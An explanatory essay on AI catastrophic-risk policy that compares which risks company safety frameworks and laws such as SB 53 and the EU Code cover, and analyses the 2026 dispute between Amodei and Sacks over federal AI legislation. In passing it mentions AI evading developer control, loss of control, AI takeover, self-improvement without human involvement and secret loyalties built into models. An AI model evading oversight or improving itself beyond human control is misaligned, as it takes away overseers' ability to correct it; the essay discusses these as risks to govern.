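Adding up the rows requires judging severity as well as probability. In an invented example, a release raises the chance of a catastrophic attack by a small group from 2% to 4% and lowers the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 3% to 2%. Two people who accept these figures could still disagree about the release. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad will oppose it, because the total rises by one point. Someone who considers the dictatorship five times as bad, since it may never end, will support it, because the one-point reduction then counts as five points against an increase of two.

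Some measures avoid this choice. Screening DNA orders hinders poisoners without restricting who may use AI. Barak also favours alignment research for this reason, since governments need trustworthy AI for oversight as much as companies need it to prevent a takeover. But alignment doesn't settle whom a system should obey, so it could also make a dictator's AI more dependable.

### Which risks the rules cover

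Companies and governments act on only some of the ways AI could cause catastrophe. AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found consensus on three areas: CBRN threats, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

The table lists what several documents name. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the first three rows give 2025 versions.

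| Document | Main risks it names |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | CBRN weapons and AI that does AI research, with cyberattacks under review |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that does AI research, misalignment |
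| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI without meaningful human oversight, AI that evades control |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, as Chin describes it | Risks inherent in models, data and systems, and risks from their use in cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics |

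The documents differ in legal force. The companies wrote the first three for themselves. The EU Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. SB 53 is a law, but it mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and lets them decide much of its content. Jackson and colleagues describe New York's RAISE Act as similar, requiring developers to disclose safety plans for severe harms and report critical incidents.

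China's framework instead divides risks into those that come from the technology and those that come from its use, and its headings are broad enough to include social effects that the other documents leave out. A revised version in September 2025 added a third group for wider consequences of AI use, such as effects on employment. Broad headings make omissions less likely but are less useful to a developer deciding what to test.

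Weapons, cyberattacks and some form of uncontrolled AI appear in nearly every row. None of the European or American documents has a heading for a company leader who seizes power, for gradual disempowerment or for a war caused by a race between states. Yet the Delphi experts rated the centralisation of power among the most severe risks.

### Two explanations for the gaps

One explanation is that developers can't measure the missing risks by testing a model. Under most frameworks, a developer tests a model and has to add safeguards or delay the release if the score passes a threshold. This suits biological weapons, because testers can check whether a model gives a novice correct laboratory advice. No test score shows that a model will cause gradual disempowerment, because the same model might support workers in one country and replace them in another, depending on wages, laws and what competitors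 do.

Even for the risks on the list, a threshold is only a rough guide. Jackson and colleagues point out that a capability test can't show whether safeguards are proportionate to the risk, and that terms such as "meaningful uplift" for weapon-makers reflect the right worry but are too vague to enforce consistently.

The other explanation is that nobody is responsible for the risks left out. A developer can take responsibility for its own model, but no single company decides how quickly an economy automates. This is partly why Google DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their plan. For a coup, the problem is that the company leaders or officials who would enforce a safeguard are also the people it has to restrain.

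The EU Code includes harmful manipulation even though it is hard to measure, so a risk can enter the rules without a good test. Unemployment is easy to measure, and many governments publish monthly figures, but the European and American documents don't require developers to manage it. These cases suggest that responsibility matters at least as much as measurement in determining which risks the rules cover. If so, better statistics on gradual disempowerment, such as AI's share of GDP, would not be enough unless some institution had a duty to act on them.

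Other parts of government may still handle a risk that AI safety rules leave out. Labour ministries deal with unemployment, and competition authorities can break up monopolies. But SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it would exclude a slow decline even if someone found a way to measure it.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

A public argument over US legislation shows how a measure meant to reduce some risks can be accused of worsening another. Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November 2026. He rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants the leading companies to slow down enough to steer development safely.

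Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) or start using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use.
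- Independent evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei argues for a law on the grounds that a single careless company can put everyone at risk even if the others behave well. Anthropic says it has already put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. A company that delays alone gives its rivals time to catch up, whereas a law would bind every company.

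The same day, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. He argued that the rules create fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but the many firms that make small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 25% at one that earns $20 million. If the smaller company closed as a result, the law would have reduced competition and left more of the industry's power with the companies that asked for the law.

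The size of this effect depends on which companies the rules cover. Sacks objects to a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations used to train a model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that leading models use about 10²⁷, or 100 times more. Companies seldom publish these figures, so the real gap may be smaller. His objection will still grow stronger if the threshold stays fixed. If training at that level costs $10 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, it will cost $2.5 million in four years, and many more firms will exceed the threshold.

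The two sides are closer on this point than the word "capture" suggests. In October Sacks had criticised a draft bill from Anthropic with the same threshold, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". According to an analysis in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller firms outside the frontier. A higher threshold that rises over time would meet much of the objection.

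Exempting small developers from the rules protects competition but leaves their models open to misuse. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers could base the threshold on what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it, but every developer would then have to pay for tests to find out whether it was exempt.

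### Accused from both directions

Anthropic's October draft also angered people who want strict rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. The harm would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

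Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill put the company's business interests ahead of safety and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

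A law with expensive paperwork and weak powers to block models would deserve both criticisms, because it would burden small firms without restraining large ones. So criticism of Anthropic from opposite sides doesn't show that its proposals are balanced. Its commercial interest doesn't show that they are bad either, since a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still prevent a catastrophe.

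In the November essay, Amodei moves towards the safety advocates' position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. The blocking power is also broader, because it covers any "unacceptable risk to the public". None of this addresses Sacks's objection, since more state laws would probably raise fixed costs.

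But concentration of power involves more than the number of companies, and the five proposals affect it differently. Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company's leaders to build secret loyalties into a model. A waiting period for only the strongest models would slow the leading companies and give others a chance to catch up, whereas a speed limit on the entire industry could keep the same companies ahead. The power to block models could prevent a disaster, but a president could also use it to punish a company that refused an improper request. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but this would help only while courts can enforce it.

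Mowshowitz points to a different trade-off in Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to lead the industry so that its safety practices spread to rivals, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks these practices are still woefully inadequate and don't justify the faster race. If he is right, work to make one company's models safer could raise the risk from the whole industry.

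### How to tell whether a measure lowers the total

To find out whether a measure removes risk or only moves it, researchers have to look beyond the systems it applies to. Suppose criminals attempt 100 serious cyberattacks a year with one company's model and 50 with models they have downloaded. The company adds a filter, and attacks with its model fall by 80%, to 20, but attacks with downloaded models rise to 110. The total falls only from 150 to 130, because three quarters of the reduction on the company's model was offset by attacks that moved to downloaded models.

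Risk can move between countries in the same way. If a US speed limit sent large training runs abroad, incidents in the US might fall while the worldwide danger stayed the same. Amodei wants to combine domestic limits with tighter controls on chips for China, stronger security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation (training a new model on the answers of an existing one). Judging whether his plan works would therefore require tracking where companies train their largest models and how quickly laboratories outside the rules catch up.

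Sacks's charge can be tested too. Economists could compare firms just above and just below the threshold to see whether those above it are more likely to close, sell themselves or stop growing. They could also track the number of new developers, the market share of the largest ones, and compliance costs as a share of revenue. If small firms kept entering the market at the same rate after the law took effect, the charge would be much weaker.

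Market share is a poor measure of political power, though. A better one might be how far the models that companies and governments use internally are ahead of those that the public, the press and the courts can use. A safety law that lengthened that lead from three months to two years would increase one of the dangers Barak describes, even if the number of companies stayed the same.

Different measures then have to be put on a common scale, which current risk models can't do reliably. A rough model can still show which uncertainty matters most. In an invented example, experts agree that a waiting period would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 8%, but disagree about whether it would leave the risk of a lasting dictatorship at 5% or raise it to as much as 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and don't overlap, the waiting period could change the total risk by anywhere from −2 to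 +1 percentage points. More research on takeover would do little to settle whether the waiting period is worthwhile, because the disagreement is about dictatorship.

Comparing US states that have frontier AI laws with states that don't may reveal little about what the laws achieved, though comparisons between places normally help. Developers tend to sell the same models in every state, so California's law may change a model's behaviour in Texas as well.

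Timing also biases the comparison. A drop in cyberattacks may show up within months, while a shift of power towards a few companies could take ten years to become obvious. A review after one year would record most of the benefit and hardly any of the harm.
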